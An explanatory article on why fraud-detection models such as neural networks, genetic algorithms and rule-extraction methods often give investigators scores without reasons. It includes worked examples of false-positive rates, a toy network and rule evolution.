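# The black-box problem in fraud detection: neural networks, genetic algorithms, case-based reasoning, and why investigators need reasons for flags

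## How fraud detectors raise flags, and what "black box" means

Fraud detection means finding the few payments, insurance claims, applications and accounts in which somebody is trying to get money by deceit. Banks, insurers and online shops handle far more cases than their staff could read, so they use software that gives each case a fraud score, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. The software raises a flag, which many firms call an alert, when the score passes a threshold. A flag means that the case deserves a check, but a statistical pattern can seldom prove that a particular person lied. An investigator is anyone who must then decide what to do about the flag, and fraud analysts are investigators who review payments in minutes or less.

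Much fraud-detection software learns from past cases instead of following rules written by people, and some of it gives the investigator a score without a reason. Such a detector is usually called a black box because people can see what goes in and what comes out, but the person who needs to know how one led to the other can't follow it. The term covers several complaints, and one can apply to a detector even if the others don't.

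### From a payment to a flag

Suppose somebody uses a card number at two in the morning to buy a €640 phone from an online shop. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe five layers of control for such payments. They based the scheme on a system that their industrial partner runs every day.

The first checks happen at the terminal. Within a few milliseconds, the card issuer's server checks that the card is active, that the balance and spending limit cover the amount and, where the card's chip allows it, that the PIN is right. Next come blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand to refuse payments. The partner's real rules are confidential, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues made up a realistic one that denies an internet payment if the website is unsecured. Blocking rules use only what the payment request contains and ignore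 the card's history. They must be fast and rarely block honest customers. The phone payment passes these rules, and the bank authorises it.

The raw record holds little more than the merchant, the cardholder, the amount, the date and the time. The system therefore computes further figures from the card's history, such as the average spend, the usual number of payments in a day and the location of recent purchases. Engineers call each of these figures a feature. Suppose this cardholder spends €35 on average and pays about once a day, and the phone is the fourth purchase within an hour. A payment of €640 is unremarkable by itself, but it looks odd next to those figures.

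The bank then scores the payment in two ways. The first uses rules that investigators write by hand, each of which assigns a score to a pattern. For example, a payment scores 0.95 if the previous one came from a different continent less than an hour earlier. The second uses a learned model, which engineers have fitted to past payments with known outcomes, to estimate how likely each new payment is to be fraud. If the model gives the phone payment 0.91 and the bank's threshold is 0.85, the payment gets a flag.

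The mathematics doesn't require a threshold of 0.85. A lower one catches more fraud but bothers more honest customers. In their formal model, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead flag the *k* payments with the highest scores each day, where *k* is the number that investigators have time to check. They concede that this is a simplification, since a real system flags payments as they arrive and cannot wait to rank the whole day's payments.

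An investigator then opens the payment in a case-management tool, sees its details and score, and calls the cardholder. If the cardholder never ordered a phone, the bank blocks the card and the investigator checks the card's other recent payments. Engineers add her verdict, "genuine" or "fraudulent", to the data they use to train the next version of the model. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, sets out the same five layers and adds a recent variation in which the system can skip the investigator for payments with very high scores and ask the cardholder directly, for instance by text message.

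In this design, the payment is scored after the money has moved, so a flag mainly prevents the next fraud on the same card. Other systems score a payment before deciding whether to let it through. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes one in which the rules combine the features with the model's score and return a decision to accept, alert or decline. FICO's *Understanding Fraud Detection to Safeguard Financial Services in an Ever-Changing Threat Landscape*, a software vendor's own account, describes the same three-way choice of approving, denying or reviewing further. Such a system can use two thresholds, which each merchant sets for itself. It approves payments that score below the lower threshold, declines those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to analysts because their scores are too inconclusive to decide the case alone. An analyst can approve the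 payment, decline it, or escalate it to a colleague with more time or authority.

The model learns from payments labelled fraudulent or genuine, so its later decisions depend on those labels. Investigators check only a small fraction of each day's payments. If a customer doesn't dispute an unchecked payment within a set period, such as a month, the system labels it genuine. The training data therefore includes some frauds labelled genuine, either because nobody noticed them or because an investigator cleared them by mistake.

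### Why learned detectors joined the rules

Fraud detection has to be automated because staff could not screen so many transactions in real time. *Intelligence systems for fraud detection*, an early article by Kingdon, a software developer in London, put Visa's load at 16 million transactions a day and the London Stock Exchange's at 35,000 trades a day, each with more than 100 data fields. This volume is usually given as the reason for using machine learning, but it only explains the need for automation, which hand-written rules also provide. A computer can apply a rule such as "different continent within an hour" to 16 million payments without having learned anything.

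The better argument is that rules are hard to write and to keep useful. Scoring rules catch only the tricks that investigators have already discovered, and only when a few features reveal them. Different experts write different rules, and the Fraud Detection Handbook adds that the rules can be incomplete and are hard to maintain. According to *ARMS*, a rule system typically performs well when first deployed, then gets worse as fraudsters change their methods; some rules stay useful, some become redundant, and some start to do harm. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (Phua, Lee and colleagues, 2005) describes professional fraudsters as supplying new or modified styles of fraud until the detector starts missing them again. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud scenarios* calls this a cat-and-mouse game and notes that honest customers' habits change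 too.

A learned model saves investigators some of this work. It can combine dozens of features in ways nobody thought to write down, and engineers can refit it to fresh labels without writing new rules. But this ability also makes the model hard to interpret. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect the model to find frauds through patterns beyond investigators' experience, and they accept that these patterns may not correspond to any rule a person could interpret. In their system, investigators can neither read nor edit the model.

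A learned model can still fall behind as fraud changes, because it summarizes past fraud and most of the labels used to train it arrive late. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, engineers usually retrain the model once, at the end of the day. But if a new trick appears at noon, an investigator can have a rule against it running by one o'clock. This is a good reason to use rules and learned models together. O'Reilly's *Fraud Prevention Evaluation and Investment*, a chapter written for practitioners, describes hybrids of the two as the most popular arrangement in fraud departments, but warns that companies mean very different mixtures by "hybrid".

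Three families of method turn up early in this history, and they differ a good deal in what they hide.

A neural network passes the features through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and sends a transformed total onward. Training gradually adjusts the weights until past frauds tend to get high scores and past legitimate payments low ones.

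A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random candidate solutions, keeps those that do best on past cases, and creates new candidates by combining the ones it kept and making random changes. After many generations, the engineer takes the best candidate, which might be a rule, a set of weights or something else.

A case-based reasoning system stores past cases and their known outcomes in a case base instead of reducing them to a formula. For a new case, the system retrieves the most similar past cases and reuses their outcomes, sometimes with an adjustment.

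Phua and colleagues found that all three methods had appeared in the fraud literature by 2000: a small neural network for card payments, evolved rules for home insurance claims, and case-based reasoning for credit applications that other methods had misclassified. They also found a hybrid in which a genetic algorithm weighted each attribute and the system then classified each case by comparing it with the most similar past cases. A detector can therefore combine methods, and a question about it may need a separate answer for each part.

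### Why most flags are false

Fraud is so rare that even a good detector's flags are mostly false positives, or flags on cases that are not fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied European online card payments from 2013 to 2015, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. Phua and colleagues list one set of credit data with a fraud rate of 0.1%.

This example applies the lower figure to a hypothetical bank with 1,000,000 payments. The bank's detector catches 80% of the fraud and flags 1% of the honest payments.

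| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,790 flags, 800 are right. That is 7.4%, or between 13 and 14 flags for each fraud. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of payments that are fraud, *c* the share of fraud that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest payments that it flags, then the share of flags that are fraud is

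*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.001, *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.01, this comes to 0.0008 / 0.01079, the same 7.4%. If the detector caught every fraud but still flagged 1% of honest payments, the share of flags that are fraud would rise only to 9.1%. Halving the false positives instead would raise it to 13.8%. For half of all flags to be fraud, with *c* still at 0.8, the detector could flag no more than about one honest payment in 1,250.

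Accuracy, the share of all payments that a detector classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. The invented detector is 98.98% accurate, but a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate and catches no fraud. Phua and colleagues observed that most fraud studies since 2001 had stopped using accuracy as a measure, and regretted that some had not.

The 7.4% is an average over all flags. The highest scores should contain a higher proportion of fraud than those just above the threshold, so an investigator who checks only the top hundred should find fraud more often than the average suggests. A score of 0.91 also need not mean a 91% chance of fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train their models on samples from which they have removed most of the honest payments, so that fraudulent and honest payments are equally common. This helps the model learn what fraud looks like, but it also inflates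 the scores. If a score of 0.91 were exactly right for such a sample, the odds of fraud would be about 10 to 1. In a stream with 0.1% fraud, those odds shrink by a factor of 999, and the chance of fraud is about 1%. The score still ranks payments well, but it would badly mislead an investigator who read it as a probability.

At five minutes a flag (another invented figure), investigators would need about 900 hours to check 10,790 flags. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that investigators can check only a few flags a day and may start to ignore new ones when too many turn out to be false. They have to find one fraud among a dozen or so honest customers, and a score of 0.91 with no reason attached looks the same on all of them. The arithmetic shows how much sorting is left to investigators, but only an experiment could show whether giving a reason with the score would help.

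### What people mean by "black box"

Two papers from 2016 distinguish at least five complaints that people could be making when they call a fraud detector a "black box". Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, includes credit card fraud detection among her examples and separates three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the onlooker's lack of technical training, and opacity that arises from the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked what people could mean when they call a model transparent. He complained that researchers used "interpretable" as though everybody had agreed on a definition, when nobody had. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and often subjective, and it sorts its models with categories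 that go back to Lipton's.

Secrecy is the simplest reason a detector is a black box. The owner knows how it works but won't reveal it, usually to keep fraudsters and competitors from using the knowledge. For example, the blocking rules of Dal Pozzolo's partner are unpublished, so readers of the paper cannot inspect them, although the investigators who wrote the rules understand them.

A model can also be a black box because it is too complex to follow, even when it is fully disclosed. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but because human patience is limited, the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. Neural networks are the standard example of models that fail this test, but other models fail it too. The learned model in Dal Pozzolo's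 experiments is a random forest, which combines the results of 100 decision trees. An investigator could in principle trace one tree, but she could not keep all 100 in her head.

A detector can also be hard to understand because its inputs mean nothing to a person. Lipton calls a model decomposable when each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and he points out that anonymous or heavily engineered features rule this out. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are usually considered easier to interpret than neural networks, but on this measure they are sometimes harder. They often need elaborate hand-built features to match a neural network's performance, while the network can work from raw fields that anyone would recognise. Even when the inputs are recognisable, their weights can be hard to interpret. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or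 lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Another source of opacity is a lack of technical expertise, which Burrell calls "technical illiteracy". An engineer may understand a detector that is a black box to the investigator using it. This kind of opacity depends on both the detector and the person, and in fraud work the person who matters is usually the one handling the flag.

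The last complaint is that nobody can say why the process that produced the detector ended with this one and not another. Writers use the term "algorithmic transparency" inconsistently here. Lipton reserves it for the learning procedure. He notes that engineers can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. A later paper, *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), counts nearest-neighbour methods as algorithmically transparent because anybody can follow how they classify a new case, which is by finding the most similar old one and copying its class. This use of the term concerns how the finished detector works, not how it was produced.

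Much of the argument about black boxes in fraud detection confuses understanding a detector with understanding how engineers found it. A short, readable rule may come from a search that nobody can justify step by step, while a search that mathematicians understand completely may produce a formula with thousands of terms. Hand-written rules are an everyday example of readable rules whose origins are hard to explain. An investigator who gives "different continent within an hour" a score of 0.95 chooses that number "arbitrarily", in the words of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, and her coworkers cannot retrace the hunch behind it. Lipton remarks that human beings have none of his three kinds of transparency, but her coworkers can still read the rule, apply it, and argue that 0.95 is too high.

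An investigator resolving a flag needs to know almost nothing beyond what training found. How training found it matters more to the people who maintain the detector. If engineers retrain a model every night, a proof that training settles on a single solution gives them some assurance about tomorrow's version. Without such a proof, they have to test each new version.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a bank publishes all 10,000 weights of a neural network whose inputs are plain ones, such as the amount and hour of a payment. Reproducing one score with a calculator, at five seconds a multiplication, would take about 14 hours, and an investigator has only a few minutes for each payment. Even if she had the time, the calculation would hardly help her understand the flag, because it would give her only 10,000 intermediate results and the score of 0.91 she already had. Researchers can use the published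 network to score millions of test payments and measure whom it flags. But it remains a black box to the investigator, purely because of its complexity.

The reverse case is a simple rule kept secret, such as one that flags a payment if the card is less than 30 days old, the amount exceeds €500, and the delivery address differs from the billing address. The rule is easy to understand, but it is completely opaque to the customer whose order the shop has stopped. If a vendor supplied it inside sealed software, it may be equally opaque to the shop's own analysts. Disclosing the rule would make it clear to both. Such a rule is also the easiest kind to uncover from outside. Someone who places enough trial orders, changing one detail at a time, can work out all three conditions, and fraudsters have the strongest motive to do so.

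A list of 500 readable rules is harder to classify. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* agrees that with a very large number of simple rules, no one could work out the decision by thought alone. Rules also interfere with each other. In the system that *ARMS* describes, rules have priorities, and switching off a high-priority rule lets lower ones act, which can change the decision. A list of 500 rules has 124,750 pairs to check for interference.

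Lipton, however, distinguishes the size of a whole model from the amount of calculation that one case requires. If three of the 500 rules fired on the phone payment, those three and their priorities account for the flag, and the analyst can read them in seconds. The manager who wants to know what will happen next week if she deletes rule 212 has no such shortcut. The list is readable for the analyst's task but close to a black box for the manager's, so calling it "interpretable" without naming the task is not much use.

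The fourth case is a short formula over anonymised inputs: flag the payment if 2 × A − 3 × B is greater than 5, where A and B are columns whose meaning has been removed. Researchers do face this problem, because banks seldom release card data in any other form; Dal Pozzolo and colleagues made part of their data public only after anonymising it. Anyone can calculate the result in their head, but they can't explain any part of the formula. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) rules out this combination, because it treats the kinds of transparency as nested, so that any model a person can simulate is also one whose parts a person can explain. One could keep the nesting by requiring a person who simulates a model to understand what the numbers stand for, but then simulatability would no longer be a test of complexity, which was its purpose.

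An investigator who learns that A was high and B was low has nothing to ask the cardholder. Whether anyone can help her depends on how the bank disguised the data. If the bank only renamed the columns, a colleague with the key can translate the formula back into amounts and hours, so the formula was opaque only because the names were secret. If each column combines many original fields into one number, the key shows only how they were combined, which may be no easier to explain to a customer than A and B.

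## Why a neural network's fraud score carries no readable reason

A neural network can remain a black box even after a bank publishes its weights, partly because of its size and partly because the effect of one input can depend on the others. The same fact can therefore raise one payment's fraud score and lower another's. This can happen with only two inputs, where the arithmetic can be checked by hand.

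### A network with two inputs

A unit in a network can add a constant to its weighted sum before a fixed function transforms the total. *Neural network models* (Wu, 1997) uses the function 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A simpler choice is max(0, total), which replaces negative totals with zero. Engineers call the units between the inputs and the final score "hidden units", which refers only to their position.

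Suppose a bank knows two things about a payment. Let *c* be 1 if somebody used the card abroad and 0 if not, and let *p* be 1 if the customer's phone is abroad and 0 if not. The network has two hidden units, and the score combines them:

- *h1* = max(0, *c* + *p*)
- *h2* = max(0, *c* + *p* − 1)
- score = *h1* − 2 × *h2*

There are only four possible payments.

| *c* | *p* | *h1* | *h2* | Score | Likely story |
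|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ordinary purchase at home |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Copied card used abroad |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Card used at home while its owner travels |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Customer paying on a trip |

The score is 1 when only one of the card and the phone is abroad, and 0 otherwise. The flag in the second row therefore depends on both locations, and "the card was abroad" is not a full explanation. A card abroad raises the score from 0 to 1 if the phone is at home, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the phone is abroad too, so its average effect over the two situations is zero.

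The network flagged the payment because the card is abroad and the phone isn't, but no single weight shows that either. The card and phone inputs each have a weight of 1 into both hidden units. The only negative weight is the −2 on *h2*, and *h2* is zero for the flagged payment, so that weight doesn't affect its score.

A network without hidden units couldn't flag only the mismatches. Its score would be *a* + *b* × *c* + *d* × *p* for some constants *a*, *b* and *d*. Both *a* + *b* and *a* + *d* would have to reach the threshold, while both *a* and *a* + *b* + *d* would have to fall short of it. But each pair adds up to 2*a* + *b* + *d*, which cannot be both at least twice the threshold and less than twice the threshold. An engineer who thought of the mismatch in advance could add a feature called "card and phone disagree", and the weight on that feature would then show the reason for the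 flag.

A different network produces exactly the same four scores:

- *h1* = max(0, *c* − *p*)
- *h2* = max(0, *p* − *c*)
- score = *h1* + *h2*

Here the first hidden unit is positive only when the card is abroad without the phone, so an engineer could reasonably name it after that situation. The original network has no unit that fits such a name. Training could end at either set of weights, and nobody could tell the two networks apart by testing them on payments.

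So the toy network does have a short reason for its flags, and a four-row table is enough to find it. This method fails as networks grow. A table for 30 yes-or-no inputs would need more than a billion rows, and some inputs, such as amounts and times, are not yes-or-no.

### How training sets the weights

The weights in a real network come from training rather than from anyone's choice. Engineers start with arbitrary values and run past payments through the network. They compare each score with the known outcome and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The usual procedure, backpropagation, works out these shifts layer by layer, from the score back to the inputs.

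Suppose the first toy network is nearly finished, but its last weight is −1 instead of −2. A payment by a customer on a trip gives *h1* = 2 and *h2* = 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The score should be 0, so the error is 1. For simplicity, only the two final weights change. Each falls by the error times the value of its hidden unit times a small step size, say 0.1. The weight on *h1* falls from 1 to 0.8, and the weight on *h2* falls from −1 to −1.1. The traveller's score drops to 0.5, which is closer to 0.

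But a payment with a copied card abroad, which scored a correct 1 before, now scores only 0.8. The next such payment in training will push the first weight part of the way back. Training makes many such corrections, and each final weight is what remains after they partly cancel out. The procedure doesn't record which payments moved which weight. Even with a full record, an investigator would only have a long list of tiny adjustments, most of them caused by payments unlike the one she is investigating.

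### HNC and the card-fraud network

Robert Hecht-Nielsen and Todd Gutschow founded HNC Software in 1986, which later developed Falcon, a widely used detector of card fraud. TechNewsWorld's *Neural-Network Technology Moves into the Mainstream* traces the early research to HNC and to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company now called FICO, bought HNC in 2002.

Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues describe how such a detector works in *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, a patent that HNC applied for in 1992 and received in 1998. A patent covers what its owner wants to protect, so its details may differ from the product that banks bought.

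The inventors argued for a network because it could capture interactions like the one between card and phone. Earlier systems compared a few single variables with cut-offs, which according to the patent could miss complex interactions, catch too little fraud and raise too many false positives. Traditional regression could include interactions, but only if a statistician found and specified each one. A network learns them during training, an ability that HNC used as a selling point but that also makes a score hard to interpret.

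The patent also shows that a real detector uses far more than two plain inputs. For each payment, the system combines current details, such as the amount, time, type of merchant and available credit, with the customer's transactions from the previous seven days and a profile summarising the last six months. From these it computes the network's input variables, such as the share of days in a month on which the customer used the card. It then rescales each variable to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. A payment of €640 might therefore reach a hidden unit as 2.3, meaning 2.3 standard deviations above average. If a value is missing, the system fills in the training average, so a gap in the record counts as ordinary behaviour.

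The profile makes a score depend on when the bank computes it. In the versions that update profiles monthly, a new month counts for one-sixth of a moving average once the profile is six months old. If a customer has averaged €400 a month and spends €1,000 this month, the average rises to €500. The real-time version updates the profile after every transaction. The same phone purchase can therefore score differently in March and in April, even if the network's weights haven't changed. An investigator who reviews a March flag in April would need the profile as it stood in March.

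With 200 variables, there are 19,900 pairs that might interact and 1,313,400 groups of three. Most of these probably don't matter, but the weights don't list the ones that do. Examining hidden units one at a time doesn't help much. In the first toy network, *h1* is positive for both kinds of mismatch and also for the customer's trip, so its value doesn't separate fraud from honest spending. In a larger network, one unit can contribute to the scores of payments that have little else in common.

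The patent describes how a bank can train a second network only on transactions that scored above a cut-off in the first. Gopinathan and colleagues report that different variables are often significant in the two networks, so a general statement about what the detector looks for may be wrong for the high-scoring payments that investigators see. The system also monitors its own detection rate and false positives. When performance drops below a preset level, it notifies the user or rebuilds the model automatically. A rebuilt network can give similar scores through quite different hidden units, as the two toy networks do, so an engineer's notes on what unit 17 responds to may then be useless.

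HNC evidently expected analysts to want more than a number. Its sample screen shows recent transactions and, next to the score, explanations drawn from reason codes. These codes are short standard phrases for the inputs that most influenced the score, and an optional extra step computes them.

By 1998, HNC was offering similar software for savings accounts, cash machines and online banking. *Sifting Out Possible Fraud* (Bankers' Hotline, 1998) describes it as comparing each transaction with the customer's normal usage and ordering its report by the money the bank might save. An account could therefore appear near the top because the sum at stake was large, and an investigator couldn't tell from its position whether its owner had done anything very odd. Horan, who ran FICO's fraud business and had worked at HNC, lists self-learning and auto-calibrating models in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics*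 (2014) among later innovations for when banks lack large sets of historical data. If a model keeps adjusting as payments arrive, an investigator has no fixed set of weights to study.

### A tax-audit network that hardly needed its hidden units

Some neural networks are easier to read. Wu's article, written in Taiwan, is about choosing which companies' tax returns to audit fully. The tax authority had few senior auditors who could do this quickly, and it wanted to preserve their expertise in software. Interviewing them failed because they were too busy to attend the meetings, so Wu trained networks on their past decisions instead.

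She had 180 cases, half of which needed a further audit. Sixteen signals described each case, including the firm's borrowing from shareholders and how its profit ratios compared with those of its industry. She coded each signal as normal or abnormal, trained on 90 cases and tested on the other 90. A network without hidden units classified 94% correctly, and one with a layer of hidden units classified 95% correctly. ID3, a program that builds a tree of readable questions, reached 90%.

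The gap between the two networks is one percentage point, which on 90 cases is less than one company. The simpler network is a weighted sum of sixteen yes-or-no signals, and an auditor could read it as a points table. A tax office that chose the network with the hidden layer would have given up that table for almost no improvement.

The test was also easy. Wu counted an output as correct only if it was close to 0 or 1, but a cutoff of 0.5 would have correctly classified every output she lists for the network with hidden units. The sixteen signals nearly determined the auditors' decisions, so hidden units could add little. Her result therefore doesn't show whether a bank needs hidden units for card payments, where fraudsters change their methods and honest cases vastly outnumber fraudulent ones.

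The labels also limited what the networks could learn. They showed which companies auditors chose to investigate, not which ones had evaded tax. The training data contained the signals and the auditor's decision, but not how the auditor weighed the signals to reach it. A network can reproduce those decisions by combining the signals differently, and then even a perfect reading of its weights would explain the network without recovering the auditor's reasoning.

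### Turning a trained network into rules

When investigators can't read a network, one option is to extract rules from it that they can read. Ryman-Tubb and Krause (2011), in *Neural Network Rule Extraction to Detect Credit Card Fraud*, call the black-box and often proprietary nature of neural networks a serious barrier to using them in automated fraud detection. To extract readable rules, they used a program that treats a trained network as an oracle, meaning that it submits made-up payments and records the network's answers without examining any weights.

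Ryman-Tubb (2011), in *Automatic Rule Discovery From Large-Scale Datasets to Detect Payment Card Fraud*, a patent application, spells out such a procedure:

1. A program divides each continuous field into ranges, such as amounts under €100, from €100 to €500, and over €500. Engineers train the network on payments in this form.
2. The program groups similar past frauds. If a fraud lies too far from every existing group, it starts a new one, and the user decides how far is too far.
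3. It averages each group into a prototype, a typical fraud of that kind.
4. It takes one field of the prototype at a time, tries every range in turn, and runs each altered payment through the network. It keeps the ranges for which the network still classifies the payment as fraud.
5. It joins the surviving ranges into a rule.
6. It removes duplicates and overlaps. Then it deletes rules that match no payment in the training data or that raise too many false positives.

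Suppose one prototype is a €600 payment at two in the morning. If the network still classifies it as fraud when the program changes the amount to anything over €500 and the time to any hour before six, the rule is "amount over €500 and time between midnight and six". The program finds this rule in a few trials, instead of searching every combination of fields.

On the card-and-phone network, one prototype would have the card abroad and the phone at home, and the other would have the card at home and the phone abroad. The method's two resulting rules would reproduce the network exactly.

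The published results are encouraging but limited. The University of Surrey's *Financial Fraud Detection*, a report on the impact of its research, describes a test on 60 million real transactions. About 4,000 of them, or one in 15,000, were frauds, worth €1 million in total and about €250 each on average. The fraud analysts who worked with the researchers found the rules easy to understand, and the rules identified both known and previously unknown patterns of fraud.

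The report gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or number of rules, and the university wrote it to demonstrate the value of its own research. When only one payment in 15,000 is fraudulent, whether a rule is usable depends on its false positives. A rule that wrongly flagged one honest payment in 1,000 would produce about 60,000 false positives on this data, or 15 for every fraud. Investigators could understand such a rule easily and still spend most of their time on false positives. The report does include evidence of demand, a £970,000 contract that Shell UK had placed for the resulting product by July 2013, but this doesn't show that the rules matched the network.

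### What the extracted rules leave out

The method's biggest weakness is that it changes only one field at a time. For example, a network might have two inputs, the amount (in the three ranges above) and the number of purchases in the last hour (one, two or three, or four or more), and clear a payment only if both are in their lowest range. If a prototype is in the middle range of both, changing either field alone never clears it. Step 4 therefore keeps every range of both fields, and the resulting rule flags every payment, including a single purchase of €20 that the network would clear.

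Step 6 would presumably delete this rule because of its false positives. That would leave no rule for the frauds behind that prototype, even though the network catches them. The method has trouble with the same interactions that HNC gave as its reason for using a network.

The rules omit some kinds of information. The program builds prototypes only from past frauds, so if the network would flag a combination that no past fraud resembles, no rule describes it. In step 4 the program varies only fields with a natural order, such as amounts, because Ryman-Tubb sees no sense in expanding unordered categories. It can therefore widen an amount into a range, but not a merchant type into a list of similarly risky types. The rules also lose the network's ranking of payments, because a rule either applies or doesn't. An investigator with 400 matches and time to check only 50 can't use the rules to decide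 which to check first.

Step 6 deletes rules that perform badly, even if they describe the network correctly. This makes sense for a bank that wants to use the rules themselves to detect fraud, which is one of the uses Ryman-Tubb proposes. It is less useful to an investigator, because the rule that would have explained a flag from the original network may have been deleted.

Extraction is still useful because analysts can review and edit the rules before anyone relies on them, and may learn about a kind of fraud they hadn't noticed. According to *Opportunities in Real Time Fraud Detection*, industry experts favour rules because they can easily understand the inputs and modify the rules. Extraction produces such rules without anyone having to discover each pattern first. It has to be repeated after retraining, though, or the rules will describe a network that the bank no longer runs.

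The number and length of the rules matter too. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Fraud Detection* (2024) warns that very large rules are of little help to practitioners. One way to keep rules short is to shrink the network first. In *Rule extraction from minimal neural networks for credit card screening*, Setiono, Baesens and Mues (2011) extracted concise rules from very small networks, and both the networks and the rules compared favourably in accuracy with other neural-network classifiers. They were screening credit card applicants, so the result may not carry over to fraud data with one fraud in thousands of payments. The training procedure in HNC's patent also shrinks the network, by penalising unnecessary weights and removing those that fall almost to zero. It does this to stop the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data, and the remaining network may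 still be too large to read.

### Large transaction models

Payment firms and banks have begun to train much larger networks on payment histories, often called large transaction models or foundation models. A typical model processes a customer's payments as a sequence, much as the language models behind chatbots process words, and first learns to predict missing or future payments. This stage needs no fraud labels, which are scarce and arrive late. Engineers then use what the network has learned for particular tasks, including fraud scoring.

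In the opinion article *The case for purpose-built generative AI in fraud prevention*, Zoldi (2026) argues that models built specifically for transactions are essential to fraud prevention. He is chief analytics officer at FICO, which sells products in this market. A useful test would run the new model and the bank's existing one on the same later payments, with each flagging the same number. Otherwise, a higher detection rate might only reflect a lower threshold.

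For an investigator, the change in inputs may matter more than the change in size. HNC's variables were hard to combine in one's head, but many of them had names, such as the share of days with a transaction. A large transaction model can replace these with an embedding, a long list of numbers that the network computes from the whole sequence of payments. Each number mixes information from many payments, and nobody has given it a meaning. Rule extraction of Ryman-Tubb's kind would then produce conditions such as "number 212 is above 0.4", which are valid but which an investigator can't interpret. A program could instead alter the original payments, which are still on file, and rerun the model. But a history of 300 payments with five fields each has 1,500 entries to vary one at a time, and many more combinations of entries.

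## Genetic algorithms: a search that gives no reasons, and rules that sometimes can be read

Ryman-Tubb's method trains a network first, then searches for rules that describe it. A genetic algorithm can search for rules directly, without a network. But engineers also use genetic algorithms to set a network's weights or choose its inputs, and the result is still a network. So an investigator who hears that her bank's detector "uses a genetic algorithm" can't tell whether its flags will come with reasons.

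### One generation, worked by hand

In this invented example, a genetic algorithm's candidates are rules for card payments, and a bank grades each rule on last month's payments:

fitness = frauds caught − 0.2 × false positives

The program writes its first rules at random. At some point the population contains these four:

| Rule | Frauds caught | False positives | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount over €900 and account under 30 days old | 40 | 60 | 28 |
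| At night and from an electronics shop | 30 | 90 | 12 |
| Amount over €500 | 55 | 250 | 5 |
| Card issued abroad | 20 | 150 | −10 |

The first step is selection, in which the program keeps the two fittest rules and deletes the others. (Many programs instead pick survivors at random, with fitter rules more likely to be chosen, so a weak rule occasionally survives.) Crossover then exchanges parts of the survivors. Here it moves "at night" into the first rule, leaving "from an electronics shop" as a rule by itself. Finally, mutation makes a random change, here from €900 to €700 in a copy of the first rule.

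The program grades the three new rules. "Amount over €900, account under 30 days old and at night" catches 36 frauds with 20 false positives, for a fitness of 36 − 4 = 32. The mutated rule catches 42 frauds with 85 false positives, for a fitness of 25, and the leftover electronics rule catches 34 with 190, for a fitness of −4. The best four of these three rules and their two parents go into the next generation, with the first rule ranked highest.

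The only reason the bank now has a rule about night-time payments is that the rule scored 32 and its parent scored 28. The new rule misses four frauds that its parent caught, but it avoids 40 false positives, which are worth 8 points at a weight of 0.2 each. Somebody at the bank chose that weight, and a manager can at least argue about it. At 0.1 the two rules would tie, and at 0.05 the parent would win by 37 to 35.

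The program could save the new rule's ancestry, but this would only show that "at night" came from a rule about electronics shops. A second run with different random numbers might produce a different rule. The investigator can still read the rule, even if no one can say much about how the search found it.

People can also take part in the selection. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research*, Williams (1999) used a genetic algorithm to generate rules for medical insurance claims and let a fraud specialist explore the rules and guide their evolution. A rule from such a system can have a better justification than its fitness score, because the specialist may have kept it for a reason she can explain.

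### What the search changes

A genetic algorithm can replace backpropagation for setting a neural network's weights. The trained network still has the same layers and complex interactions, so it is no easier to interpret.

Tuning an existing scoring system has a similar limitation. Duman and Özçelik (2011), in *Detecting credit card fraud by genetic algorithm and scatter search*, combined a genetic algorithm with a related search method to improve a detector that a bank was already using. They aimed to reduce the total cost of its mistakes rather than the number of mistakes, which is the usual goal. They reasoned that a thief uses up a card's whole available limit, so they counted that limit as the cost of missing a fraud. Missing one fraud on a card with €5,000 available is then as bad as missing 25 frauds on cards with €200 each.

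They report very successful results on real data compared with the bank's existing practice. The new goal is easy to explain to a manager, but an analyst can't use it to find out why a particular payment got a high score. A later paper, *Solving credit card fraud detection problem by the new metaheuristics migrating birds*, applied a different search procedure to the same problem and got better results than the genetic algorithm. An analyst would find the scores no easier or harder to understand, because that doesn't depend on which search tuned them.

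People can sometimes interpret the numbers a genetic algorithm evolves. In a hybrid method covered by the same survey, He et al. (1999) evolved one weight for each attribute of general practitioners' records. Unlike a neural network's weights, these weights show which attributes count most.

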